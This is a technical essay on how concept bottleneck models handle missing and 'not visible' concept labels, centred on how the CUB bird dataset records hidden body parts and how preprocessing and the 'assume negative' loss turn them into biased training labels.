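# Hidden, unannotated and "not visible" concepts in the training data of concept bottleneck models

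## What does a concept label record, and what can a "no" mean?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first predicts human-readable properties of its input, called concepts, such as "has a yellow belly", and then predicts a class from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) applied this older idea to modern neural networks and tested it on grading arthritis in knee x-rays and identifying bird species in photographs. CBMs are appealing because a person can read the predicted concepts and correct them, which is called an intervention. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact, she can change that value, and the predicted grade may change with it.

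Somebody has to label the concepts in the training data, and for many images there is no usable answer. The bird may have its back to the camera, the annotator may not have been asked about the concept, or the radiologist's report may not mention the finding. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers published since 2020 and listed the ten datasets that CBM researchers use most. Five of the ten have some unrecorded concept values. One of these is CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, which 72 of the papers use. A standard training pipeline still needs a number for every entry, so unrecorded values are often entered as 0, which also means "absent".

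### From photograph to species

Suppose a photograph shows a yellow warbler from the side. The model's concept predictor converts the pixels into a score between 0 and 1 for every concept, perhaps 0.93 for "yellow belly", 0.04 for "red belly" and 0.10 for "hooked bill". The label predictor then predicts the species from these scores alone. Koh and colleagues' bird model has 112 concepts and a label predictor with a single linear layer, so each species has one weight per concept. A high score for "yellow belly" might add to the warbler's total and subtract from the crow's.

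In the formal set-up of Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, the score approximates the probability that the concept is present, given the image. Training moves the score towards that probability by comparing it with a stored label, 1 or 0, and the usual comparison is the binary cross-entropy loss. For a predicted score *p* and a stored label *c* it is

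$$L(p, c) = -\,c \log p \;-\; (1 - c)\log(1 - p)$$

If the stored label is 1, only the first term remains, and a score of 0.93 gives a loss of 0.07. If the stored label is 0, only the second term remains, and the same score gives a loss of 2.66. Training then pushes the score down strongly, whatever the reason for the 0, because the formula has no term for that reason.

What the concept predictor learns from many such comparisons is a frequency. Take a hundred photographs that look alike to the network, sixty of them with a stored 1 for "yellow belly". The score with the lowest average loss is 0.6, whether the other forty birds had grey bellies or had bellies that nobody could see. (Koh and colleagues give the rarer 1s extra weight on CUB, where the imbalance is about 1 to 9. That raises the scores, but they still follow the stored labels.)

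The concept predictor and the label predictor can be trained in three ways. In independent training, the concept predictor learns from images and stored concept labels, while the label predictor learns separately from the stored concept labels and the classes. In sequential training, the concept predictor learns first, and the label predictor then learns from its scores. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising the class loss plus the concept losses, with a weight that sets how much the concepts count. On CUB, Koh and colleagues measured species errors of 24.0 per cent for independent, 24.3 for sequential and 19.9 for joint training, against 17.5 for an ordinary network of the same kind.

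The choice of training scheme also determines how a false 0 affects the label predictor. In independent training, the label predictor trains on the false 0 itself, as if it were a fact about the species. In sequential and joint training, it trains on predicted concept scores, which the false 0 has lowered.

### Five situations behind a stored 0

In the simplest case, the belly is in full view and plainly grey, and the annotator finds no yellow on it. This is the only kind of "no" that everyone agrees means "absent".

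An annotator looking at a bird photographed from behind cannot see its belly, and so cannot tell from the picture what colour it is. Parts are often hidden in photographs of wild animals. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to pose, occlusion and low resolution, and reports that wing and tail concepts are especially prone to it. CUB records a certainty code for each answer, from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definitely), but the code may not be kept in the training data.

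A 0 can also mean that no one checked for the concept. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses a vocabulary of 4,751 concepts for ImageNet, a large general-purpose image collection. For each training image, the pipeline uses OWLv2, a detector that searches pictures for whatever a text query names, to look only for the concepts that belong to the image's class. Every other concept gets a 0. The paper acknowledges that an unqueried concept is unannotated and that no one has verified its absence, and a human audit of 453 concept–image pairs supported this.

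Labels can also be missing from medical data, in this case according to a rule. The Osteoarthritis Initiative, the source of Koh and colleagues' knee x-rays, had radiologists grade bone spurs and most other features only in participants who had at least one knee with an overall arthritis grade of 2 or more at some visit. Koh and colleagues, following earlier work, set these features to zero for everybody else. Zero is a sensible guess for healthy knees, but with the zeros in place the concepts could no longer separate most x-rays of grade 0 from those of grade 1, and the researchers had to merge the two grades.

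An annotator may also have seen the part but been unsure how to label it. Shade can make a yellow belly look buff, and if the annotator ticks "buff" with little confidence, the resulting 0 for "yellow" looks more certain than the annotator was. Koh and colleagues mention a similar problem, in which some crowdworkers call a belly red and others call the bellies of the same species rufous, a reddish brown. Each image in CUB had one annotator, who was not a bird expert, so there is no second set of labels to show which zeros were doubtful.

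Last, the concept may not apply. A moulting bird that has lost its tail feathers has neither a forked tail nor a rounded one. If the concept means "there is a tail here and it is forked", then it is false for this bird and 0 is the right label. But a model or person who takes that 0 as evidence of a rounded tail is making a mistake.

Of these zeros, only those for the grey belly and, on a strict reading, the lost tail rest on an observation that the property is absent. A label is an assumed negative when the true value is missing and the training data store "absent" in its place. A dataset can easily store missing values separately. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) labels at most 1,000 images per concept and uses 1 for present, 0 for absent and −1 for not annotated. But the labelling model has to mark each concept as present or absent in every image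 it examines, so a hidden part is still recorded as one or the other.

### When the concept itself is missing

In all these cases, the table has a column for "yellow belly" but no trustworthy entry for this photograph. A different problem arises when the vocabulary lacks the concept altogether. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this concept incompleteness, meaning that the training concepts fail to capture all the information the task needs. Espinosa Zarlenga's example is a model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales.

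The two are easy to confuse because incompleteness also produces rows of zeros. Skirzyński and colleagues give a clean example with cartoon robots, which a CBM sorts into two fictional types. One clue is whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat. The training pictures contained six foot shapes, and the vocabulary had one concept for each. In the test pictures, 40 per cent of the robots had a shape outside the six, so every foot concept was false for them. Those zeros were correct, but they didn't record whether the feet were pointy or flat. With every concept set to its true value, the model classified 77 per cent of these robots correctly, against 92 per cent of the others. When the vocabulary instead had a single concept for pointy versus flat, it classified 91 per cent of these robots correctly and 93 per cent of the others.

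Better entries in the existing columns could not have closed that gap. Missing labels can be left out of the loss or filled in, but neither remedy helps when the concept has no column.

### A question about the bird and a question about the picture

The concept "yellow belly" can mean either that the bird has a yellow belly or that a yellow belly is visible in the photograph. Whether a hidden belly counts as missing information depends on which meaning is used.

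For a photograph of a yellow warbler taken from behind, the answer to the question about the picture is no. That answer is correct and complete, and it is useful for training because it teaches the concept predictor to give a high score only when yellow feathers are in view. The picture doesn't settle the question about the bird, and a 0 for that question would be false. A single column cannot serve both questions, because the same photograph needs a 0 for the first and a blank (or a 1, from someone who knows the species) for the second. Whoever builds the dataset has to choose between them. Without a deliberate choice, each label will still be an answer to one question or the other, and which one may vary between images.

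The choice rescues only the hidden part. If OWLv2 never received a query about the belly, the answer is unknown under either question.

Koh and colleagues' labels for CUB tend to describe the bird rather than what is visible in the photograph. They replaced the image-level labels with class-level labels, which all photographs of a species share and which are set by a majority vote among the annotators' answers. If most photographs of a species have "yellow belly" marked as present, one taken from behind also gets a 1. Saralajew and colleagues compared the two sets of labels and found that they agree on about 82 per cent of image–concept pairs. Hidden parts explain only some of the disagreement. The vote also overrides real differences within a species, such as those between males and females, and annotators sometimes mark hidden concepts as present, such as body and tail concepts in a photograph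 that shows only a head.

Koh and colleagues' models matched the class-level labels about 97 per cent of the time. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a predictor that reported only what each photograph shows could not score that high, because it would agree with those labels on roughly 82 per cent of pairs. To do better, a predictor has to infer unseen parts from other signs of the species.

An experienced birder who sees only the head can also infer a yellow belly, so the model's prediction is reasonable if the label describes the bird. If the label describes the picture, the prediction is wrong, and a user who checks the scores against the photograph will find a confident "yellow belly" where no belly is visible. Saralajew and colleagues want concepts to be visible in the image, which seems the better default for a model that people are meant to be able to check.

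Labelling concepts by what each picture shows lowers accuracy. The best classifier trained on the true image-level labels alone identified the right species in 37.5 per cent of test photographs, while published CBMs commonly exceed 70 per cent. Noisy annotation explains part of that low figure, but some loss is unavoidable because a warbler's concept labels change when it turns its back, even though its species stays the same.

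### Why a label is missing

For anyone who wants to know about the bird itself, the next question is why the label is missing. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. As an example, a dataset might contain 500 photographs of warblers and 500 of ducks, in which 250 of the warblers and 50 of the ducks actually have yellow bellies, or 30 per cent overall.

Labels are missing completely at random when the chance that a label is missing does not depend on the bird, the picture or the answer. For example, a disk fault might erase one label in five at random. The remaining labels are then a smaller but fair sample.

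Labels are "missing at random", a misleading name, when the chance of a gap depends on information the dataset records but, given that information, not on the missing answer. Suppose 60 per cent of belly-colour labels are missing for ducks, because they sit on water that hides their bellies, and 10 per cent are missing for warblers, regardless of colour within each group. Yellow bellies are then over-represented among the remaining labels, because warblers are over-represented and more often have yellow bellies. Since the dataset records species, an analyst can calculate the yellow-bellied share within each group and weight it by the group's full size, which again gives 30 per cent overall.

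Labels are missing not at random when the chance that a label is missing depends on the answer itself, even after accounting for everything recorded. For example, annotators might hesitate between yellow, buff and orange and skip the question, leaving 30 per cent of yellow bellies unrecorded but only 10 per cent of the others. Skirzyński and colleagues simulate this kind of missingness with the same ratio, making a label three times as likely to be missing when the concept is present. In radiologists' reports, labels are probably missing more often when the concept is absent, since people write down what they find more readily than what they don't.

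| Kind of missingness | Labels left | Yellow among them | Apparent share | Can the recorded data correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | 800 | 240 | 30% | No correction needed |
| At random, given the species | 650 | 245 | 38% | Yes, species by species |
| Not at random | 840 | 210 | 25% | No, not without outside knowledge |

These figures leave the missing labels blank. Filling them in with 0s distorts even the mildest case. After the disk fault, 240 recorded yellow bellies out of 1,000 photographs would give 24 per cent instead of 30.

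A belly hidden by the bird's pose looks like the duck case, because the pose is visible in the photograph and doesn't depend on the belly's color. But the correction for the ducks worked only because some of them still had labels. Photographs taken squarely from behind may have no belly labels at all, in which case every estimate for them relies on other views of the same species. The knee x-rays have the same problem. The overall grade, which determined who got the detailed reading, is recorded for everyone, but for participants whose knees never reached grade 2, the dataset has no bone-spur readings to test the zeros against.

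## How does the CUB bird dataset record a part that cannot be seen?

In CUB, unlike the knee x-ray data, a person looked at every photograph and answered questions about every part of the bird. When a part was out of sight, that person could mark it as not visible. These marks are still in the public files, but they are in a different column from the answers. A programmer who reads only the answers will find the same 0 for a yellow belly that is hidden as for a belly that is plainly grey.

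### Twenty-eight questions per photograph

*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes a collection of bird photographs found by searching the photo-sharing site Flickr for each species. Several workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, checked each image. Most species ended up with about 60 photographs. Some of the birds are flying or swimming, and others are perched partly hidden by branches.

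Wah and colleagues took their concepts, which CUB calls attributes, from an online tool for identifying birds. The 312 concepts fall into 28 groups, and each group is one question on the worker's screen. The questions offer, for example, 15 belly colours, six tail shapes and three bill lengths. Three questions, on size, overall shape and main colour, concern the whole bird. The other 25 ask about particular parts and cover 278 concepts, so most of what CUB records depends on which way the bird is facing.

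### What one answer looks like in the file

The dataset's readme, which the GitHub user shiyegao has reposted under the title *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, sets out the format. (Its overview gives 322 concepts, evidently a slip, since a later passage has 312.) The workers' answers fill a text file with one line for each photograph and concept, which comes to about 3.7 million lines. Each line holds five values: the photograph's number, the concept's number, a 1 for present or a 0 for absent, a certainty code, and the time in seconds that the worker took. A made-up line might read:

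`5001 204 0 4 6.2`

Concept 204 is "yellow belly", according to the list of names in *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub* from PyTorch Concepts, a software library for concept-based models. So the worker who looked at photograph 5001 was definite that the belly had no yellow on it, and took 6.2 seconds to answer.

*Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* (Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo, 2023) gives the four certainty codes: 1 means not visible, 2 guessing, 3 probably and 4 definitely. Workers therefore choose "not visible" from the same list they use to say how sure they are. This file has no separate yes-or-no field for visibility.

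A worker answers one question about belly colour, and the answer is stored in the file as 15 lines, one per colour, numbered 198 to 212. The table shows three hypothetical answers.

| Concept | Grey belly in plain view | Buff belly in deep shade | Belly out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203, grey | 1, code 4 | 0, code 2 | 0, code 1 |
| 204, yellow | 0, code 4 | 0, code 2 | 0, code 1 |
| 212, buff | 0, code 4 | 1, code 2 | 0, code 1 |
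| The other 12 colours | 0, code 4 | 0, code 2 | 0, code 1 |

All three photographs have a 0 for "yellow belly". Without the certainty code, their lines would differ only in the photograph's number and the time.

Someone who saw zeros on all 15 belly-colour lines could suspect that the belly was hidden, because a visible belly must have some colour. But the usual concept loss compares each concept only with its own label, and a single 0 for yellow belly doesn't show whether the belly was hidden or was another colour.

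The dataset also includes a table of percentages, with a row for each species and a column for each concept, but no certainty codes. The readme defines each figure as the percentage of the time that a human thinks the concept is present. This definition doesn't specify whether photographs that hide the relevant part count in the total. For a species with 60 photographs, of which 36 have a 1 for "yellow belly" and 20 hide the belly, the figure would be 60 per cent if the hidden bellies count and 90 per cent if they don't.

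### Why code 1 is not a low degree of confidence

Codes 2 to 4 record how confident a worker is in the present-or-absent label, but code 1, "not visible", is not a level of confidence. A worker who marks the belly as not visible has made no guess about its colour, not even a very weak guess that it isn't yellow. Baugh and colleagues nevertheless describe all four codes as degrees of confidence.

Any calculation that uses the codes as a scale will treat a missing guess as a weak one. In one of their experiments, Saralajew and colleagues trained on CUB's image-level labels and weighted each label by its code, using 0.1, 0.4, 0.75 and 1 for codes 1 to 4. This is a sensible way to reduce the influence of doubtful labels, but a hidden belly still counts as "not yellow", with a tenth of the weight of a belly that the worker definitely saw.

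The code also applies to the whole answer, not to each colour. The worker who guessed "buff" for the shaded belly was probably deciding between buff and yellow, and may have been quite sure that it wasn't blue, but the file gives "blue belly" the same code 2 as "yellow belly".

When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the answers with code 4, the highest of the three degrees of confidence, agreement between the image-level and class-level labels rose from about 82 per cent to about 84. This is a small gain for discarding some 45 per cent of the data. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a class-level label can be wrong about a particular photograph.

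In *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026) gave language models the concepts that a CUB worker had marked as present and asked them to pick the species from seven to nine candidates. Adding the worker's certainty about each concept raised the models' macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives every species equal weight, by 2 to 8 percentage points. Models that were also given the photograph gained at most about 2 points. The certainty codes are therefore of some use for deciding which evidence to trust, but the certainties attached to a photograph were little better than chance at predicting whether a model would get its species right.

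Chatterjee and colleagues leave absent concepts out of their lists, and their only certainty labels are "guessing", "probably" and "definitely". If "yellow belly" is not on the list, the belly could have been grey or hidden, and the model has no information about which.

I would not conclude from these results that the code column is dispensable.

The choice between "probably" and "definitely" depends a good deal on the worker. The distinction between code 1 ("not visible") and the other three codes is likely to be the most reliable information in the column, because it depends mostly on the bird's position, such as whether its belly faces the camera.

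### Fifteen points on the body

CUB's second record of what is visible comes from a separate task, in which Wah and colleagues had five workers per photograph locate 15 parts of the bird: the back, beak, belly, breast, crown, forehead, nape, tail and throat, and the left and right eyes, legs and wings. One file contains every worker's clicks. Another has one line for each part, with the median position of the workers' clicks as the part's centre and a flag that is 1 if the part is visible and 0 if it is not.

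The workers who placed these keypoints only had to find the belly, not judge its colour, and a belly in deep shadow may be easy to find even when its colour is impossible to describe. The keypoint flags may therefore be weaker evidence about colour than they seem, even though they come from five workers and each certainty code comes from only one.

The 15 points also match the 28 questions only loosely, so Saralajew and colleagues had to draw up their own mapping. Belly colour goes with the belly point, but the colour of the underparts goes with both belly and breast, and head pattern goes with crown, forehead and nape. Anyone using the flags has to decide whether the underparts count as visible when only the breast is showing. Size, overall shape and main colour have no point.

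CUB records the colours of the upper tail and under tail separately, but it has only one point for the whole tail. In a photograph taken from above, that point's visibility flag should be 1 even though the underside is hidden, so the flag and a "not visible" answer for under-tail colour are both correct.

### Which parts are out of sight most often

Saralajew and colleagues compared the groups of concepts and found large differences in how often the annotators could not see the part. Overall colour and size are visible much more consistently than the wing and tail concepts. (Size is not entirely safe, though. CUB's size categories are in inches, and a photograph of a whole bird may contain nothing to measure it against. In one of the audit's example photographs, size is among the concepts that the annotator could not observe.)

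The audit also gives a rough upper limit on how often "not visible" occurs across the dataset. For the 112 concepts that most CBMs use, about 55 per cent of the image–concept pairs have code 4. The other three codes share the remaining 45 per cent, so "not visible" must account for less than that, and probably much less.

A hidden part produces many zeros at once. Four of the 28 questions are about the tail, and they cover 40 concepts. If a branch hides the tail and the worker marks all four answers as not visible, all 40 concepts are recorded as zero for that photograph.

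The groups with the most hidden parts are also those where image-level and class-level labels agree least, and Saralajew and colleagues conclude that poor visibility is a main cause of the noise in CUB's labels. That is plausible, but some of these concepts would be hard to label in any photograph. A non-expert may struggle to tell a notched tail from a forked one even with the whole tail in view. *Recognizing Part Attributes with Insufficient Data* (2019), which studies how to recognise such concepts automatically, also found the back and tail labels so noisy that it left them out, reducing its part concepts from 278 to 204. It did not establish how much of the noise came from hidden parts.

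### When the records contradict each other

Workers sometimes marked concepts as present on parts that were not visible, such as the body and tail concepts in the photograph of a bird's head. Saralajew and colleagues say such problems are frequent across the dataset but give no count for this kind.

An error like this is harder to catch than a hidden belly labeled 0 with code 1, because the worker has given a positive answer and the certainty code doesn't show that the part was out of sight. The keypoint flags may help, since the five workers who looked for the tail in the same photograph should have failed to find it. If a concept is marked as present on a part whose flag is 0, the label is suspect.

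The opposite conflict, with code 1 (not visible) in the attribute file and a flag of 1 (visible) for the part, is less clearly a mistake. The worker may have overlooked a visible part, or may have seen too little of the belly, for example, to judge it. In the under-tail example, the same combination occurs even though neither annotation is wrong.

The file format also allows a line to have both a 1 for present and code 1 for not visible, which contradict each other. Baugh and colleagues' published procedure for preparing the data skips a line only if it has both a 0 and code 1. A line with a 1 and code 1 would therefore count as present, even though the worker marked the part as not visible.

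To test whether a model looks at the right part of the bird, Saralajew and colleagues combined the two records. They used a concept only if it was labelled present, the certainty code was 3 or 4 and the matching keypoint was visible. (The model also had to predict the concept.) With image-level labels, this left about 77,000 image–concept pairs. The rule works well for picking out clear positive examples, but it leaves out the zeros and so gives no guidance on how to treat them.

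### What workers had no way to record

A worker who could see only the lower half of a belly had to either describe that half or mark the belly as not visible. The answer "yellow, probably" is recorded as code 3 whether the belly was half hidden or fully in view but poorly lit. The keypoint flag doesn't record partial visibility either, because it is either 0 or 1 and refers to a single point. There is also no code for a part that doesn't exist, so a moulting bird without tail feathers and a bird whose tail is outside the frame can both be marked "not visible".

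The attribute file also contains no record of disagreement between workers, because only one worker described each photograph. Wah and colleagues hoped that researchers would study ways of combining several workers' answers, which the keypoint clicks make possible for the positions of parts but not for colours and shapes. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) describes graded labels that later researchers collected, in some cases from several people per image. The readme defines each line of the attribute file as one combination of image, concept and worker, but none of the five values identifies the worker, so readers cannot use the file to check whether a run of strange answers came from the same person.

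Finally, workers could not indicate how they knew an answer. If a branch hid a male cardinal's belly, one worker might recognise the bird by its crest and enter "red, definitely", while another might mark the belly as not visible. The first worker's entry would match that of someone who saw the belly, apart from the time taken.

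## What happens to "not visible" when CUB is prepared for training?

Most people who train a CBM on CUB use a version that Koh and colleagues prepared from the workers' original answers. Each photograph in it has 112 concept labels, and all photographs of a species have the same ones. Koh and colleagues chose each label by a vote among the photographs of the species, leaving out "not visible" answers, and then gave the result to every photograph, including those where the body part is hidden. Reading only the answer column would instead label every concept describing a hidden belly as 0.

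### From 312 answers to 112 labels

The first step is the majority vote. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, Koh and colleagues give every crow a 1 for "black wings". Otherwise, they give every crow a 0. They do this separately for each concept in each species, which makes 62,400 votes.

The second step removes rare concepts. It keeps only those that the vote marked as present in at least 10 of the 200 species, which leaves 112 of the 312 concepts. The third step replaces each photograph's own answers with the 112 labels of its species.

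The source code of PyTorch Concepts lists the concepts that are kept. Six of the 15 belly colours remain: brown, grey, yellow, black, white and buff. "Red belly" and "rufous belly" are both removed, although confusion between the two was Koh and colleagues' example of why the answers needed cleaning. No concept for red remains for any part of the bird. Only one of the six tail shapes, "notched", remains.

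The filter keeps or drops a concept according to how many species have it, regardless of how often photographs show the body part. Annotators often could not see the tail, yet the filter keeps 14 of the 40 tail concepts (35 per cent), close to the 36 per cent it keeps overall.

The filter also removes a clue that a part is hidden. Before filtering, zeros for all 15 belly colours suggested that the belly was not visible. Only six of those colours remain after filtering, so a male scarlet tanager in full view can also have zeros for all of them.

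### Does a hidden belly count as a vote?

Koh and colleagues' paper doesn't specify whether photographs that hide the wings count towards the total when checking that more than half show black wings. This can change the label. Suppose CUB had 30 photographs of a species, the belly was visible in 18, and the workers marked it as yellow in 12. The species would be labelled as having a yellow belly if only the 18 photographs counted, but not if all 30 did.

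| Treatment of hidden bellies | Votes for yellow | All votes | Share | Label for the species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as "no" | 12 | 30 | 40% | Absent |
| Left out | 12 | 18 | 67% | Present |

Like the procedure of Baugh and colleagues, the voting script released with the paper skips any answer that has both a 0 and code 1 ("not visible"). It counts every other answer equally, whether the worker was guessing or certain. So the species in the example gets the label "present".

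This is the better rule if the label is meant to describe the bird. Counting hidden bellies as "no" would make the label depend on how people photograph the species. A duck usually photographed on the water, for example, could be labelled as having no belly colour.

The rule is lopsided, though, because a "yellow" answer still counts when the worker marked the belly as not visible. Suppose that eight of the 18 visible bellies were yellow. That is 44 per cent, so the concept would be absent. If three workers had also entered "yellow" for bellies they marked as not visible, the count would be 11 out of 21, or 52 per cent, and the concept would be present.

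The script also counts ties as "present", whereas the paper's wording, "more than 50%", would make them absent. Ties become more likely when hidden parts leave only a few votes. If none of the photographs showed the belly, the script would treat the zero-zero count as a tie and give the species a 1 for every belly colour. That should rarely happen with CUB's dozens of photographs per species, but anyone who reuses the script on a smaller dataset should check for it.

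### Yellow bellies that nobody can see

After the vote, all 30 photographs in the example are labelled 1 for "yellow belly". The label matches what the worker saw in 12 of them. In six others, the worker saw the belly but did not mark it as yellow, perhaps because the bird was a female or a juvenile, and the vote replaces that observation with a 1. In the remaining 12, the belly is not visible.

All of those last 12 labels are wrong if the label describes the picture, but most are probably right if it describes the bird. Two thirds of the visible bellies were yellow, so about eight of the 12 hidden ones should be too, provided that the pose is unrelated to the colour.

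Koh and colleagues acknowledge that birds of one species do not always share the same concepts, with exceptions when parts are out of sight or when birds differ in sex or age. They do not specify whether a label is meant to describe the photograph or the bird. Hidden parts are exceptions only if it describes the photograph, because a bird's belly stays the same colour when it is out of sight.

The vote can also produce a false 0 for a part that is clearly visible. For example, in 30 clear photographs of a species with a dull breast, 12 workers might call the breast grey, ten brown and eight buff. No colour gets more than half the votes, so the species gets a 0 for all three and has no breast colour in the training data.

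The same 112 labels go into the test files, so researchers also score the concept predictor against them. In the yellow-belly example, a predictor that output "yellow belly" only for the 12 photographs where a worker saw one would score 40 per cent on this concept. A predictor that identified the species from its head and output the usual belly colour for that species would score 100 per cent.

### What later software does with the certainty codes

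Koh and colleagues use CUB's visibility information when they simulate interventions, but not during training. Later researchers have mostly used the prepared labels unchanged. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) introduce a widely used CBM variant that represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. They prepare CUB the same way and describe its 112 concept annotations as complete.

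"Complete" here means that the concepts are enough to determine the species, not that somebody observed every entry. The copying helps make them complete. Saralajew and colleagues found that each species' list of 112 labels is unique, so the list identifies the species even when the photograph shows only half the bird.

During training, concept embedding models also replace randomly chosen concept scores with the copied labels, so that the model learns to respond to interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this RandInt. When a photograph hides the belly, the label predictor may therefore receive a full score for "yellow belly", whatever score the concept predictor gave.

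PyTorch Concepts' current loader, the code that reads the dataset into memory, downloads the prepared files from the repository for concept embedding models. It takes the 112 labels, the species and the location of the photograph from each record, and ignores the certainty codes. It also downloads the original CUB archive, which contains the workers' answers and certainty codes, but doesn't use them to build the labels.

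An earlier version of the PyTorch Concepts loader had an option that used the certainty codes. It drew each label at random, with the probability of "present" set to 0.5 for "not visible" and "guessing", 0.75 for "probably" and 1 for "definitely". For a hidden belly, 0.5 is not neutral, because it makes each of the six colours as likely to be present as absent. The default settings also appear to contain a mistake. According to a comment in the code, the probability should be reversed when a concept is absent, but the table has the same numbers for present and absent concepts. A concept that the worker had definitely ruled out would therefore be drawn as "present" every time. The option was off by default, and the current loader no longer has it.

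The released script has a setting that keeps the workers' own answers for the 112 concepts, for researchers who want labels for individual photographs. With this setting, the hidden belly gets a 0.

| Version of the labels | Hidden belly, species voted yellow | Hidden belly, species voted grey |
|---|---|---|
| Class-level labels | "Yellow belly" = 1 | "Yellow belly" = 0 |
| Image-level labels | "Yellow belly" = 0 | "Yellow belly" = 0 |
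| Earlier random option, default settings | 1 or 0, equally likely | 1 or 0, equally likely |

None of these versions leaves the entry blank. With image-level labels instead of class-level ones, a hidden yellow belly is no longer wrongly marked as visible. But if the label is meant to describe the bird, the image-level label is an assumed negative.

### Which way the class-level and image-level labels differ

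Saralajew and colleagues found that the image-level and class-level labels agree for about 82 per cent of all answers and about 84 per cent of the 55 per cent or so marked "definitely". They also counted the two kinds of disagreement separately. In 64 per cent of the disagreements, or 65 per cent among the "definitely" answers, the worker marked the concept as present in the photograph but the class-level label is "absent". The other 35 to 36 per cent are like the hidden yellow belly, with an image-level 0 and a class-level 1. The table below converts these percentages into counts for 1,000 typical pairs. Because the percentages are rounded, each count could be off by a few.

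| Certainty of the worker's answer | Pairs | Labels agree | Image "present", class "absent" | Image "absent", class "present" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All codes | 1,000 | 820 | 115 | 65 |
| "Definitely" | 550 | 462 | 57 | 31 |
| "Probably", "guessing" or "not visible" | 450 | 358 | 58 | 34 |

### How much of the disagreement comes from hidden parts?

Saralajew and colleagues regard poor visibility as a main cause of the noise in CUB's labels, but they also describe the mismatch as structural, because discarding uncertain answers hardly reduces it. The discarded answers include every one in which a worker marked a part as not visible, so one would expect a larger improvement if hidden parts caused most of the disagreement.

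However, the small rise from 82 to 84 per cent is weaker evidence against them than it looks. For a species whose only belly colour is yellow, a hidden belly adds six zeros to the image-level labels, one for each belly colour kept in the dataset, including yellow. Five of the six match the class-level labels, which gives 83 per cent agreement, close to the average for the whole dataset. Removing such photographs would therefore barely change the average, even though each one labels the bird's actual belly colour as absent.

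The direction of the disagreements gives a better estimate. A hidden part with a stored 0 can disagree with the class-level label only if that label is 1. Of the 180 disagreements in the table, 65 have a stored 0 and a class-level 1. In 31 of those, the worker answered "definitely", so the worker had evidently seen the part. Hidden parts could have caused the other 34, just under a fifth of all disagreements. The true share is probably lower, since some of the 34 come from workers who saw the part and were guessing or only fairly sure.

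This estimate depends on the voting rule. If the script had counted hidden bellies as "no", those votes could have outnumbered the votes for visible yellow bellies and turned the class-level label to "absent". Every photograph with a visible yellow belly would then have disagreed with its class, and hidden parts would have caused some of the 115 disagreements in the other direction. The script prevents this by leaving hidden zeros out of the vote. Hidden parts can still add to the 115 when a worker marks a concept as present on a part that the photograph doesn't show, but that is as much a worker error as a visibility problem.

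Differences within a species explain some of the rest. Suppose a species has 18 photographs of black males and 12 of brown females, all in plain view. The vote labels the species black. Each photograph of a female then disagrees with the class labels twice, because the worker marked brown as present and black as absent. A worker who picks the wrong colour for a male has the same effect. These cases add equally to both kinds of disagreement, so they cannot explain why one kind is nearly twice as common as the other.

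Split votes can explain why concepts are more often seen in the image but absent from the class than the reverse. If 30 workers each describe one photograph of a species and divide between grey, brown and buff with no majority, the class is assigned none of these colours. All 30 photographs then show a colour that the class lacks, and the reverse mismatch never occurs. Workers who tick several colours for one part would add to this surplus. The surplus therefore suggests that many species have questions on which no answer won a majority. Some of those split votes will reflect real variety in plumage and others a disagreement over words, but the two cannot be told apart from CUB's answers alone because each photograph has only one description.

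Visibility matters more in explaining why a class-level label sometimes marks a concept as present when the worker did not. Hidden parts could account for up to 34 of these 65 cases, about half. The share is probably higher for wing and tail concepts, since those parts are hidden most often.

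## When does counting a missing label as a negative bias the concept predictor?

When a photograph hides a bird's yellow belly, CUB's image-level labels record it as 0 for training. The average loss is lowest when the predicted score equals the share of photographs labeled 1 among those the network can't distinguish, so the size of the resulting error can be calculated.

### The score that training aims for

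Write *p(x)* for the probability that the concept is truly present, given the image *x*, and *e(x)* for the recording rate, the probability that a concept truly present in such an image is recorded as present. Assume for now that nobody records a concept that is absent. A stored 1 then needs both a yellow belly and an annotator who recorded it, which happens with probability *p(x)e(x)*. Everything else becomes a 0. For a score *q*, the average cross-entropy loss is

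$$-\,p(x)e(x)\,\log q \;-\; \bigl(1-p(x)e(x)\bigr)\log(1-q)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives the best score:

$$q = p(x)\,e(x)$$

Suppose 100 photographs of birds look alike to the network, 80 of the birds have yellow bellies, and annotators recorded the yellow belly for 60 per cent of those 80. If missing labels count as negatives, the training data contain 48 ones and 52 zeros, and 32 of the zeros belong to yellow-bellied birds. The score that best fits these labels is 0.48, but the true probability is 0.8. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the network predicts "absent" for all 100 birds, although 80 have yellow bellies.

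A recording rate is often the product of several probabilities. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives the example of doctors who test both ill and healthy patients but may store only the positive results, so the rate is the probability of a test times the probability that the result is stored. For the bellies, a rate of 0.6 could mean that annotators answered the question for 75 per cent of the photographs and recognised 80 per cent of the yellow bellies among them.

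In *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*, Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021) call training with missing labels counted as negatives the "assume negative" loss. They think it is perhaps the most common approach when a dataset records only what is present. In their survey of such datasets, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) call the assumption naive and say it is popular because it lets people use standard training methods unchanged.

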